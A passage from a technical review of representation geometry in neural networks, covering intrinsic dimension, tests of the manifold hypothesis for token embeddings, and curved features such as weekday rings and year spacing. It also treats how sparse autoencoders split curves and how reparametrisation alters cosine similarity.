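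*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduces the mid-layer peak in intrinsic dimension with 100-word passages, and finds a second peak near the last layer in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) estimates the intrinsic dimension at mostly 5 to 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 numbers per vector. In Llama models, a lower dimension in the last layer went with higher accuracy, but the paper calls this only a weak proxy for generalisation.

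### Why the true dimension cannot rise

The rising part of these profiles conflicts with a theorem by Schulte and Rügamer, which shows that a layer can't increase the dimension of the data if it stretches distances by at most a factor L. They define the dimension at a point by how quickly the share of the data within a distance r of it shrinks as r goes to zero. In d dimensions, the share shrinks like r^d. Everything within r of an input ends up within Lr of the corresponding output, so the ball of radius Lr around the output contains at least as much of the data as the ball of radius r around the input. The share around the output therefore can't shrink any faster, and the dimension there can't be higher.

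Nearly all standard layers, including ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a finite Lipschitz constant, at least on bounded inputs. Yet *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measured an average 16% increase in dimension from ReLU. Since a Lipschitz map cannot increase dimension, the increase must come from the estimate.

A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible prompts form a countable set. The activations they produce at any layer are also countable, and a countable set has dimension zero. An intrinsic dimension estimate of 20 or 30 must therefore measure something other than the dimension of that set.

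Schulte and Rügamer found that in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.5, and both distances grow by 2, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.17. If every ratio in a dataset changed this way, the estimated dimension would rise from 2.5 to 6.5. The estimates also rose and fell with an entropy that measures how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions, and Schulte and Rügamer propose interpreting the dimension profiles as reflecting this spread. An earlier result doesn't fit this interpretation well. When Ansuini and colleagues counted the directions needed to explain 90% of the variance in VGG-16, the profile looked much the same before and after training, while the TwoNN profile changed completely.

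The theorem concerns the limit as distances shrink to zero, which no finite sample reaches. A ribbon one millimetre wide looks one-dimensional when measured in centimetres. If a layer widens it to a metre, it looks two-dimensional at that scale, although its true dimension was always two. The smoothness argument depends on the distance from a new input to the nearest of a finite number of examples, so the relevant dimension is the one at that scale. The rise and fall in estimated dimension can be a real change in geometry, but the estimates are not the number of coordinates needed to describe the activations.

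### Counting tokens in growing balls

An estimator of intrinsic dimension returns a value whether or not the data lie on a manifold. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) introduces a test that can reject the manifold hypothesis and applies it to input embeddings.

One way to test whether tokens lie on a manifold is to count how many are within a distance r of a chosen token and measure how the count grows with r. If the tokens are an even sample of a d-dimensional manifold, the count grows like r^d for radii below the reach. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope d. A significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold.

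Robinson and colleagues also test a weaker hypothesis, which allows a space to have different dimensions at different scales. They call such a space a fiber bundle. For example, suppose 100,000 points are spread evenly over a strip 10 units long and 0.1 wide. Doubling the radius of a ball around a point in the middle from 0.02 to 0.04 quadruples the number of points inside, from about 126 to 503. Doubling it from 1 to 2 only doubles the number, from 20,000 to 40,000. The slope of log count against log radius falls from 2 to 1 once the ball is wider than the strip. Robinson and colleagues prove that a fiber bundle's slopes can only decrease as the radius grows, so a significant increase counts against both the fiber bundle and the manifold hypotheses.

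The tests covered every token in GPT-2, Llemma 7B (a model for mathematics), Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, at a significance level of 0.001. The last column shows how many rejections to expect by chance if every token satisfied the hypothesis and had one uncorrected test.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fiber bundle rejected, smaller radii | Fiber bundle rejected, larger radii | Chance level for the manifold test |
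|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 | 50 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The tests reject the manifold hypothesis at 195 of about 165,000 tokens, and uncorrected tests would produce about 165 rejections by chance. Robinson and colleagues say that their p-values account for multiple testing, but they don't describe the correction. If the values are corrected, all 195 rejections stand; otherwise, most could be false alarms, though probably not all. If all were false alarms, about half of the 195 p-values would be below 0.0005, but 129 are. The rejections at seven tokens, with at least one in each model, would stand even if we divided a 5% significance level by the size of the vocabulary. These tokens include "Xan" in GPT-2, "clojure" in Llemma, "CV" in Mistral and "psychotic"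 in Pythia.

Robinson and colleagues describe the tokens that fail in GPT-2 as ones that can only begin a word, such as "laughable" and "nuance". But their list marks only 45 of the 68 this way, and they don't report how common such tokens are in the whole vocabulary, so it isn't clear that they fail unusually often. They describe Pythia's failing tokens as nearly all word fragments or meaningless strings, yet the list includes "Hebrew", "reasonable" and "chairman". They also connect failures of the fiber bundle test to words with several meanings or grammatical roles, such as "affect" and "monitor". This is plausible, but many English words with several meanings pass.

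According to the paper, Llemma and Mistral have the same tokens, but different tokens fail in each model. Robinson and colleagues take this as a sign that training shapes the irregularities, though chance failures would also differ between the models.

### What a rejection means

Even a correct rejection has several possible causes. The hypothesis tested includes a minimum reach, which limits how sharply the manifold can bend. Robinson and colleagues chose this minimum by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that a failing token may still sit on a smooth manifold that bends more sharply than they allowed. The token may instead sit at a singularity, where no smooth surface fits at any magnification, such as the pinch between two sausages in a chain.

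Uneven density could also produce a rejection. Suppose tokens lie on a flat plane, with 100 per unit area in a disc of radius 1 and 1 per unit area outside it. Measured from the centre of the disc, the slope is 2 up to radius 1. It drops almost to zero between radius 1 and 2, because the count grows only from 314 to 324, and it climbs back towards 2 at large radii. The plane would fail both tests at a token at the centre. Real tokens may not be spread evenly either, since tokenisers include clusters of related items such as numbers and fragments of code.

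The tokens in a finite vocabulary are isolated points, which technically form a zero-dimensional manifold, so the test concerns a hypothetical surface from which they are a small sample. Robinson and colleagues also cite as evidence the variation in local dimension, which at smaller radii has quartiles of 9, 48 and 220 in Mistral. But in 48 dimensions, doubling the radius should multiply the number of neighbours by 2⁴⁸, and there are only 32,016 tokens. In Llemma all three quartiles equal 4,096, the full number of coordinates. Estimates this high show that a token's neighbours begin abruptly at nearly the same distance, but they are weak evidence about the dimension of a surface.

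### From irregular embeddings to unstable answers

All of this concerns the embedding table, but a model's later layers work with vectors that depend on context. Robinson and colleagues give two theoretical arguments that the table's irregularities still matter.

One of their arguments is about the length of the prompt. If T is the space of single tokens, sequences of w tokens form the product of w copies of T. They argue that if T is not a manifold but the sequences of some length form one, the sequences one token longer cannot, so at most every other length could give a manifold. Their lemma is too general as stated: in 1959 the topologist R. H. Bing described a space that isn't a manifold, but whose product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The conclusion holds for the irregularity they emphasise, a dimension that varies from token to token, because dimensions add up in a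 product and the variation remains. But the argument applies to lists of separately embedded tokens, not to the activations that attention computes from them.

The other argument concerns the output of a generic transformer whose tokens lie inside a manifold of dimension d. If the token vectors have ℓ coordinates and the context window holds w tokens, the responses contain a faithful topological copy of the space of prompts, provided we collect more than 2wd/ℓ output tokens and no more than w. For Mistral, with d = 48 and both w and ℓ equal to 4,096, 97 tokens are enough. Pythia needs 217. All four models meet the condition when d is measured at larger radii, but GPT-2 and Llemma don't when it is measured at small radii.

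Robinson and colleagues conclude that a prompt with an irregular token will probably get less stable responses than an equivalent prompt without one. This is an inference, since the study ran no prompts and leaves such experiments to future work. The theorem doesn't imply it either, because a faithful copy in the topological sense preserves a pinch point but not distances. A network could carry the pinch point through to its output while every small change of input had a small effect. "Generic" also means that exceptions are rare among all possible transformers, and training might select an exception. A direct test would compare responses to matched prompts, some containing the failing tokens and others containing tokens of similar frequency that pass.

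### Several manifolds instead of one

Even if image data don't lie on a single manifold, they would still have a lot of structure. According to Schulte and Rügamer, Brown and colleagues argued in 2023 that image datasets lie on a union of manifolds. Images of the same category seem to share a connected region, separate from those of other categories, and the estimated dimension differs between categories. Pictures of the digit 1 might vary in slant and thickness, while an 8 can also vary in the sizes of its two loops. A union of manifolds doesn't explain the rising dimension estimates, since the theorem applies to each manifold separately. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates for single ImageNet categories also rise in the early layers of ResNet-34.

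The pieces may also touch. A disc with a line attached to its edge is two-dimensional in one part and one-dimensional in another, and isn't a manifold at the point where they meet. Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius proposed in 2020 that words with several meanings lie at such points. Robinson and colleagues take their interpretation of "monitor" from this proposal. Activations could consist of pieces joined in this way and still contain smooth curves for single features such as dates.

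This is a bigger problem for geodesic distance than for the smoothness argument. If two tokens lie on separate pieces, no path on the set connects them, so the geodesic distance between them is infinite. Earlier work by Robinson and colleagues found tokens that seem to be isolated in this way in most of the models they studied. Predicting from near neighbours requires much less, because Kpotufe's result allows the dimension to differ from place to place. A new input only needs enough examples nearby on its own piece.

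## The shapes of single features and the distances along them

Even if a model's activations as a whole do not form a manifold, the part of each activation that encodes one feature might. Looking for that part requires an assumption about how a network combines its features in a single vector. The usual one is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature has its own direction in activation space and that the network adds the directions together. For an input x, the representation is

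Ψ(x) = Σ ρ_f(x) v_f

where the sum runs over the features present in x, v_f is a fixed vector of length 1 for feature f, and the positive number ρ_f(x) measures how strongly f is present.

This formula suits features that are either present or absent, such as a text being in Arabic. It is awkward for dates, because a single direction can encode a value only as a length, and lengths do not wrap around from December to January. Modell and colleagues use an extended version that gives each feature a subspace V_f instead of a direction:

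Ψ(x) = Σ ρ_f(x) v_f(x), with v_f(x) in V_f and ‖v_f(x)‖ = 1

The direction within V_f now depends on the feature's value. For weekdays, V_f could be a plane. The strength ρ_f(x) would then measure how strongly the text concerns a day of the week, and the angle of v_f(x) would indicate which day.

The extension needs a further condition, since otherwise we could put all features into one large subspace and call them a single feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues propose that a feature must not be reducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two statistically independent groups, or into two groups of which one is zero for part of the inputs. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way. Points spread evenly around a whole circle do not split, because a horizontal coordinate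 of 1 means the vertical one must be 0, and rotating the axes doesn't remove the dependence. If there are only seven points on the circle, they are reducible by the strict definition, because an axis through two of them leaves the other coordinate at zero for two sevenths of the data. In practice, the team scores how close a feature comes to being reducible.

### Rings of weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B without telling the method which concepts to look for. They started from sparse autoencoders and their dictionaries of directions. The search had three steps:

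1. Group the dictionary's directions by cosine similarity.
2. Rebuild each activation using only the directions in one group.
3. Plot the rebuilt points along their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which they vary most.

In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week in order around a ring, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. Mistral had rings for days and months. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the team's irreducibility score ranked days 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Combining the same two measurements differently moved months to 105th, so the ranking is fairly rough. The rings usually appear in the second and third components. The first component tracks how strongly the feature is present, which changes the ring's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

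The order of the points is good evidence that the rings are real. Seven points can go around a ring in 360 orders, not counting reflections, so the chance of finding the calendar order by luck after looking at four planes is at most 1 in 90. Twelve months can go around in about 20 million orders. Gupta and colleagues avoid choosing a plane. For every weekday ring they fitted, the shortest closed route through the seven average vectors visits the days in calendar order, even when they measure distances using all of the model's dimensions.

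The word "circle" describes the order of the points better than their exact shape. When Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's representations of weekdays and months in three dimensions, the rings bent up and down along the third dimension, which a flat plot hides.

### What lies between the days

The days in these plots sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. Engels and colleagues tried to fill the gaps with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral, the early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late phrase closer to Tuesday, as we would expect if the ring represented continuous time.

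Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B with 22 clock times for each day and found the same kind of shift, but of at most 6.3°. If the position on the ring followed the clock, midnight would be halfway to the next day, about 26° from the centre of an evenly spaced day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. The model does represent the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lies outside the plane of the ring.

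Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps between days either. Sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation along one day's spoke towards the centre of the ring, not around the ring towards the other day. For days two apart, an even split between them reduced the activation's average distance from the centre from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed.

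In ordinary web text, the vectors for a single weekday scatter by 0.65 ring radii across contexts, so the weekday vectors can seem to fill the space. Most of this scatter arises because the context shifts all seven days together. When Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days at the end of the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven vectors, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven separate clusters remained.

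The weekday ring is therefore better described as seven points in a circular order. This may be the right representation for a concept with seven values, but it is little evidence about whether colours or temperatures form continuous curves. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

### Comparing rival shapes

A plot that looks like a ring does not tell us whether another shape would fit better. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turn the question into a competition between shapes. Each candidate shape specifies a distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ) between any two values of a concept. For a circle, with the year scaled to run from 0 to 1, this is the straight-line distance between two dates on the circle. The method then looks for a linear map W from the activations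 x to three dimensions that reproduces these distances, by minimising

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over all pairs. It scores each shape by how far the distances are off for examples that it did not use to find W.

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes for concepts of time: straight lines, semicircles, each of these with logarithmic spacing, two kinds of circle, and unordered clusters. Each prompt described what three people did and when, and ended with a question about one of them. The models were from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. A separate test on cities used shapes suited to a globe.

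| Concept | Best shape in most models |
|---|---|
| Date in the year | circle |
| Season, from the same dates | clusters |
| Duration, from 1 day to 4 years | line with logarithmic spacing |
| How often something happens | line with logarithmic spacing |
| Location of a city | sphere |

The date and season tasks used the same text except for the final question. The dates lay on a circle when the question was who did something first, and in clusters when it was who was born in spring. The shape therefore depends on both the feature and what the model has to do with it.

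Several things weaken the comparison. The scores for different shapes were often close, and Tiblias and colleagues had to resample their data 500 times to identify a clear best fit. Their prompts also used logarithmically spaced durations, which they acknowledge could have produced the logarithmic result. Finally, the comparison can only identify the best of the shapes that researchers thought to include.

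Another difficulty is that one representation can contain more than one of these shapes. A spiral staircase seen from above is a circle, and its height alone gives a line. Similarly, if a model represents numbers along a helix, one linear map recovers a perfect circle and another a perfect line.

For a concept with few values, a linear map can even create the shape. If the vectors for the seven days are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any seven points, including a ring with the days in scrambled order. Testing on new sentences doesn't reveal this if they mention the same seven days. A stricter test would fit W on some of the days and check where it puts the others. Dates have the same problem in a milder form, because they are built from 12 month names and 31 day numbers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that linear maps can recover many functions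 of the input even from networks with random weights. The rings that Engels and colleagues found are less open to this objection, because the grouping and the principal components were computed without using the calendar.

For two-digit addition and multiplication in three models, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, instead compare shapes by calculating how probable the activations are under each one, averaged over all the ways of placing it in the space. A flexible shape spreads its probability over more possibilities, so unnecessary flexibility doesn't raise its average. The activations must also be at least about 150 times as probable under the best shape as under a smooth cubic curve.

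In all 338 cases with strong support for an exact shape, that shape was a torus or a "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes with the value. The line, the circle and the ordinary helix are special cases of the ribbon, so this result refines earlier reports of helices more than it contradicts them.

Kumar and colleagues also ask whether a shape belongs to the concept it seems to represent. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines the answer's last digit, so a ring of last digits might be a by-product of how the model represents 21. To test for this, they removed the directions of related concepts from the activations and fitted the shapes again. They classify a shape as inherited if the evidence for it did not increase, which happened in 81% of 1,330 cases. This percentage depends on which related concepts they listed, and for some concepts, including last digits, the method almost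 guarantees that a shape will be classified as inherited. The average vector for each last digit is a weighted mean of the average vectors for products such as 21, so removing the products' directions also removes the last digit's direction.

### Why a curve bends through many dimensions

One coordinate is enough to specify a date, but the curve that represents dates may wind through many dimensions. Modell and colleagues explain this by what the next layer can compute. Much of a layer's computation consists of linear readouts, which multiply the numbers in a vector by fixed weights and add up the results.

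Let z run from 0 for the year 1900 to 1 for 1999. If the model represents z along a straight line, every linear readout has the form a + bz, which can only rise, fall or stay constant, so it cannot peak in the middle of the century. If the model uses the curve (z, z²), the linear readout 4z − 4z² is 1 in the middle and 0 at both ends. Adding z³ as a third coordinate allows readouts that rise, fall and rise again.

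If a curve's coordinates include all the powers of z from z⁰ to zᵖ, a linear readout can compute any polynomial in z of degree p or less. Modell and colleagues keep all vectors at length 1, so their version takes p + 2 dimensions, one for each power and one to adjust the length. They suggest that networks would benefit from arranging features this way, but the example doesn't prove that training produces such curves.

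Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, makes the link between shape and readouts exact. If a concept's representation adds to the rest of the activation and its value is independent of the rest, the curve has the form

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

where the u's are fixed vectors and the f's are the functions of z that linear readouts predict best. Finding the functions therefore also finds the shape. An ordinary linear probe tests one function chosen beforehand, usually z itself, while Modell's method searches for the functions.

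He applied it to 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, using activations from the middle of Llama 2-7b and testing on half of the works. Linear readouts predicted some of the functions more accurately than they predicted the release year. After a rotation that makes the functions easier to interpret, the first five roughly separated the decades. For 17,381 places in the United States, many of the functions each picked out a single state.

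This may explain why several shapes can fit the same feature well, since a curve that supports many readouts has many projections. But the independence assumption is doubtful for music. Disco songs mostly date from the 1970s, so a function that picks out the 1970s may partly detect a genre, much as one digit in a multiplication can get its shape from another.

### From cosine similarity to path length

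We can know that a feature lies on a curve without knowing what the distances along it mean. Modell and colleagues define a feature as a metric space, meaning a set of values with a distance between each pair. The definition covers a feature that is simply present (one value), a classification such as a family tree (separate values, with distance measured along the branches), and continuous features such as years or colours.

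Their first assumption, the continuous correspondence hypothesis, is the continuous one-to-one match between values and directions described earlier. The unit vector φ(z) represents the value z. They also assume that the set of values is compact, which for ordinary sets of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its endpoints. The inverse of φ is then also continuous, so φ is a homeomorphism. Compactness rules out the earlier example, in which a continuous one-to-one map could close the week into a loop because the week ran up to midnight on Sunday without including it.

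The second assumption is the earlier condition that the cosine similarity of nearby values at distance d equals g(d²), with g smooth and decreasing at zero. The constant √(−2g′(0)) in their theorem about path lengths follows in a few steps. For two vectors u and v of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u · v = 2(1 − cos(u, v))

Identical values have a cosine similarity of 1, so g(0) = 1. When d is small, g(d²) is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², which gives

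‖u − v‖² ≈ −2g′(0)d², and so ‖u − v‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d

Each short step on the curve is therefore about √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the matching step between values, with an error at most proportional to the step's length squared. If we cut a path into n equal steps, each error is at most of order 1/n², so the total error is at most of order 1/n and vanishes as n grows. So the whole path on the curve is exactly √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the path through the values.

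Suppose, for example, that the cosine similarity of two years is e^(−d²/200), where d is the number of years between them. Then g′(0) is −1/200 and the factor is 0.1.

| Years apart | Cosine similarity | Straight-line distance | Distance along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 1.41 | 3 |
| 90 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 9 |

Cosine similarity and straight-line distance barely distinguish pairs of years 30 apart from pairs 90 apart. Distance along the curve does distinguish them, although it depends only on similarities between close neighbours.

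The square in g(d²) is essential. If cosine similarity instead followed Shepard's exponential law, e^(−d), two values a small distance d apart would be about √(2d) apart in the representation. Cutting one unit into 100 steps would give a total length of 14, and cutting it into 10,000 steps would give 141. The curve would be infinitely long, so distance along it would be meaningless. A bell-shaped similarity, which Shepard expected for stimuli that are hard to tell apart, satisfies the condition.

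### Colours, dates and years

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on three features. For colours and dates, they gave sentences with English colour names and phrases such as "1st January" to an OpenAI embedding model that turns a text into 3,072 numbers. To study years, they used the year-related part of the activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, which a sparse autoencoder had isolated.

To estimate distances along a curve, they linked each point to its K nearest neighbours, using the smallest K that kept all the points connected, and measured the shortest route through the links. One wrong link between distant parts of a curve can make many of the estimated distances too short. They say they often have to remove such links by hand.

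For dates, distance along the curve was nearly proportional to the number of days between two dates in the yearly cycle, with a correlation of 0.97. Cosine similarity did not track the number of days between dates that were far apart, which the theory allows. For colours, the paper used distance around the colour wheel as the metric and describes the match as only weakly plausible.

Both tests used a metric chosen before the distances were measured, so they could have failed. However, the fit with a simple metric depended on keeping only the first few principal components. The discarded components often had clear structure too, so the calendar describes only part of the embedding.

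Modell and colleagues ranked the years by their distance from 1900 along the curve, and this ranking had a Spearman correlation above 0.99 with the true order. However, the years were not equally spaced along the curve. When the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), counting back from GPT-2's release in 2019, distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with differences between the transformed values.

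### Testing the logarithmic scale

If we choose a new scale for a feature after seeing how its representation is spaced, we can always find one that fits. On any curve of finite length that does not cross itself, we can relabel each point by its distance from one end, measured along the curve. The distance along the curve between two points is then exactly the difference between their labels, so the curve matches an interval perfectly, however unevenly the years were spaced. When the metric is chosen this way, the claim that a feature and its representation have the same geometry means only that their points are in the same order.

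Modell and colleagues did not go that far, since they used a simple formula with a date fixed by something outside the data. But they chose the logarithm after equal spacing had failed, so we need to know whether other formulas would also give a correlation near 0.99.

It doesn't separate them well. Suppose the distances in GPT-2 followed log(2019 − year) exactly. Over all pairs of years from 1900 to 1999, other scales would still have high correlations with these distances:

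| Scale compared with log(2019 − year) | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| equal spacing | 0.93 |
| square root of (2019 − year) | 0.98 |
| log(2040 − year) | above 0.99 |

A correlation of 0.99 is good evidence that spacing expands towards the present, but weak evidence for a logarithm over a square root, and almost no evidence for 2019 over 2040. The data barely test the attractive interpretation that connects 2019 with GPT-2's release date.

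New predictions could still support the formula. The midpoint it gives for the century's curve, about 1970, is not a new prediction because the formula was chosen using those years. Its predictions for later years are more distinctive. The distance from 2017 to 2018 should be log 2, the same as from 1900 to about 1960, while log(2040 − year) makes the distance from 2017 to 2018 about 15 times shorter. Another test would be whether the best starting date shifts with the release year when a different model is used. The metric could also predict behaviour, such as the model confusing years more often when they are close on this scale.

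In his 2026 paper, Modell treats a concept as a topological space, which has no distances. This version of the theory doesn't address how the points are spaced, but it keeps their order and the shape of the curve, the parts for which the years give the strongest evidence.

### What sparse autoencoders do to a curve

A sparse autoencoder adds together single directions from a dictionary, with weights that are never negative. This design follows the original linear representation hypothesis, but it is not obvious what happens when a feature is a curve.

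Four directions (right, up, left and down) can exactly rebuild every point on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with at most two active at a time. If only one direction may be active, the autoencoder needs many more to keep the error small. With n evenly spaced directions, the largest error is sin(π/n), which is 0.43 for 7 directions and 0.05 for 60. Training encourages the autoencoder to use few directions at once, so it may learn many specialised directions rather than a few shared ones.

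Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve. In compact capture, a small fixed group of directions rebuilds the whole curve, as the four directions do for the circle. In shattering, different directions cover separate stretches of the curve. In dilution, many directions cover overlapping stretches, and no small group rebuilds the whole curve.

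They first used artificial data made by adding together known shapes, such as circles, spheres and Möbius strips, and obtained all three outcomes by varying how many directions could be active at once. Compact capture worked best with about four active directions. They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found dilution, with far more directions needed to rebuild a curve than the number of dimensions it occupied.

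For calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some directions that respond to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one direction labelled as cold weather and another labelled as extreme heat, at opposite ends of the curve. Each label is accurate for its part of the curve, but neither shows that there is a temperature scale. The company says it is developing alternatives to sparse autoencoders, so it has an interest in showing their limits.

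Recovering a curve then means finding which directions belong together. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three directions for each of colours, days and temperature, and found that cosine similarity failed to group them correctly. Grouping them by how often they are active together worked much better, and so did a statistical model that also accounts for directions that systematically tend not to be active together. Applied to a whole dictionary, the statistical model recovered temperature, colours and political bias. It also recovered a curve that nobody had specified in advance, for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call it a workaround, because many directions respond to a mixture of things.

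The failure of cosine similarity seems to conflict with the work of Engels and colleagues, who used it to find the weekday ring. The number of directions may explain the difference. Seven directions spaced evenly around a circle each have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours, so a method that links similar directions can connect all seven. Three evenly spaced directions have a similarity of −0.5 with each other, so the method would not link them.

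Dilution also complicates the measurement of years in GPT-2, because those activations had passed through a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder that uses more directions for some years than for others could change the spacing along the rebuilt curve without changing the order of the years, so some of the expansion towards recent years might come from the autoencoder rather than GPT-2. Measuring the spacing in GPT-2's original activations would test this, but would require another way to separate the years from everything else in the vector.

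## Networks with the same outputs and different distances

The distance between two activations is specific to the network's weights. A network with other weights can give exactly the same outputs but have different distances between the same inputs' activations.

Suppose a layer computes a representation h, and the next step multiplies h by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix D,

(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

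A network that computes Dh instead of h, and uses WD⁻¹ instead of W, therefore gives the same output for every input. This change to the network's internal coordinates and weights is called a reparametrisation.

For example, if two inputs have representations (1, 1) and (1, −1), and W is the row (1, 3), the outputs are 4 and −2. If D multiplies the first coordinate by 10, the representations become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and WD⁻¹ is (0.1, 3). The outputs are still 4 and −2, but the cosine similarity of the two representations rises from 0 to 99/101, or about 0.98.

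The change can also alter which inputs are nearest neighbours. Before it, the nearest neighbour of the input at (1, 1) is a third input at (2, 1), which is 1 away, while the input at (1, −1) is 2 away. Afterwards, the third input is 10 away and the second is still 2 away, so the second is now the nearest.

D is a homeomorphism, so it preserves connected pieces, holes and the order of points along a curve. It also keeps straight lines straight, so convex sets stay convex. If the weekdays lie on a circle, D keeps them in calendar order around a ring, but it can stretch the circle into a long ellipse with unequal steps between the days.

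The two networks agree on new inputs as well as training inputs, so they generalise equally well. Euclidean distance in a hidden layer therefore can't explain why a trained network generalises, unless there is a reason to prefer one set of coordinates. The nearest-neighbour bound holds in both networks, but it may be useful in one and far too loose in the other.

The earlier layers also have to produce Dh. If h is a matrix times the previous layer's output, multiplying that matrix by D does this. If the layer ends with ReLU, multiplying each coordinate by its own positive factor still works, because ReLU(10x) = 10 ReLU(x). Mixing the coordinates generally doesn't work, because the result can contain negative numbers, which ReLU never outputs. Keeping the same outputs then requires adding a linear step to the network's architecture.

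### How much the neighbours change

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Jericho Cain measured the effect in two small image classifiers. One recognised handwritten digits from the Digits dataset, and the other classified CIFAR-10 images with 68% accuracy. Cain applied an invertible transformation D to a hidden layer of each network and compensated for it in the final layer. Every prediction stayed the same, and rounding changed the underlying scores by only about 0.00001.

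| | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in cosine similarity | 0.133 | 0.050 |
| Jaccard overlap of the ten nearest neighbours | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The Jaccard overlap is the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on at least one. An overlap of 0.72 means that D replaced about 16% of the neighbours, because two lists of ten that share 8.4 neighbours contain 11.6 distinct neighbours in total, and 8.4/11.6 is 0.72. Cain overstates the change by reading 0.72 as meaning that roughly 28% of the neighbours changed.

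The effect grows with the ratio between D's largest and smallest stretch. At a ratio of 1, D is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and the cosines don't change. At a ratio of 20, the average cosine in the CIFAR-10 network changed by 0.08, about 23% of each image's ten nearest neighbours were new, and 37% of images had a different nearest neighbour.

The outputs are guaranteed to stay the same by algebra, so the experiments only show how much the distances change, which depends on the D that Cain chose. They don't show that training would ever produce such stretched coordinates. They come from a single author, cover only small networks, and don't test the normalisation steps that language models use.

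### Cosine similarity in recommender systems

In some models, training does not determine the coordinates. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, study matrix factorisation, a method for recommending films or products. The system gives each user and each item a vector and predicts the user's interest in the item from the dot product of the two. Multiplying the first coordinate of every user vector by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every item vector by 10 changes no prediction.

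Training usually includes a penalty on large numbers, called regularisation, and the form of the penalty determines whether this freedom remains. Suppose each vector is a single number, a for the user and b for the item, and ab must equal 6 to fit the data. A penalty of (ab)² is 36 for every such pair, so it leaves the scale free. A penalty of a² + b² is 37 for 6 and 1, 13 for 3 and 2, and lowest, at 12, when both are √6, so it fixes the scale.

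Steck and colleagues prove the general version. Under the first penalty, the cosine similarities between items are arbitrary. When the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a similarity of zero. Under the second penalty, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, the similarities between items differed greatly from one permitted scaling to another.

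A regularisation scheme that determines the distances uniquely may still give the wrong ones. *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems* (2015) had already pointed out that the distances depend on the regularisation, even among schemes of this kind. Steck and colleagues leave open whether their unique solution gives the best similarities. They expect similar problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different regularisation.

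*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training objective causes the problem. Keeping every item vector at length 1 during training, as many embedding models do, removes the freedom to stretch them, because a stretch would change their lengths. Normalising the vectors after training is too late, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed the angles between them.

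This reply is mostly right, but its proof misses an exception. The four vectors (±0.71, ±0.71) all have length 1. Multiplying their first coordinates by √1.5 and their second by √0.5 keeps them at length 1 but changes the cosine similarity of (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) from 0 to 0.5. With many vectors in varied directions, no such rescaling exists. Requiring length 1 then makes the cosine similarities unique, but researchers still have to test whether they measure similarity of meaning.

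### Coordinates affect what a network learns next

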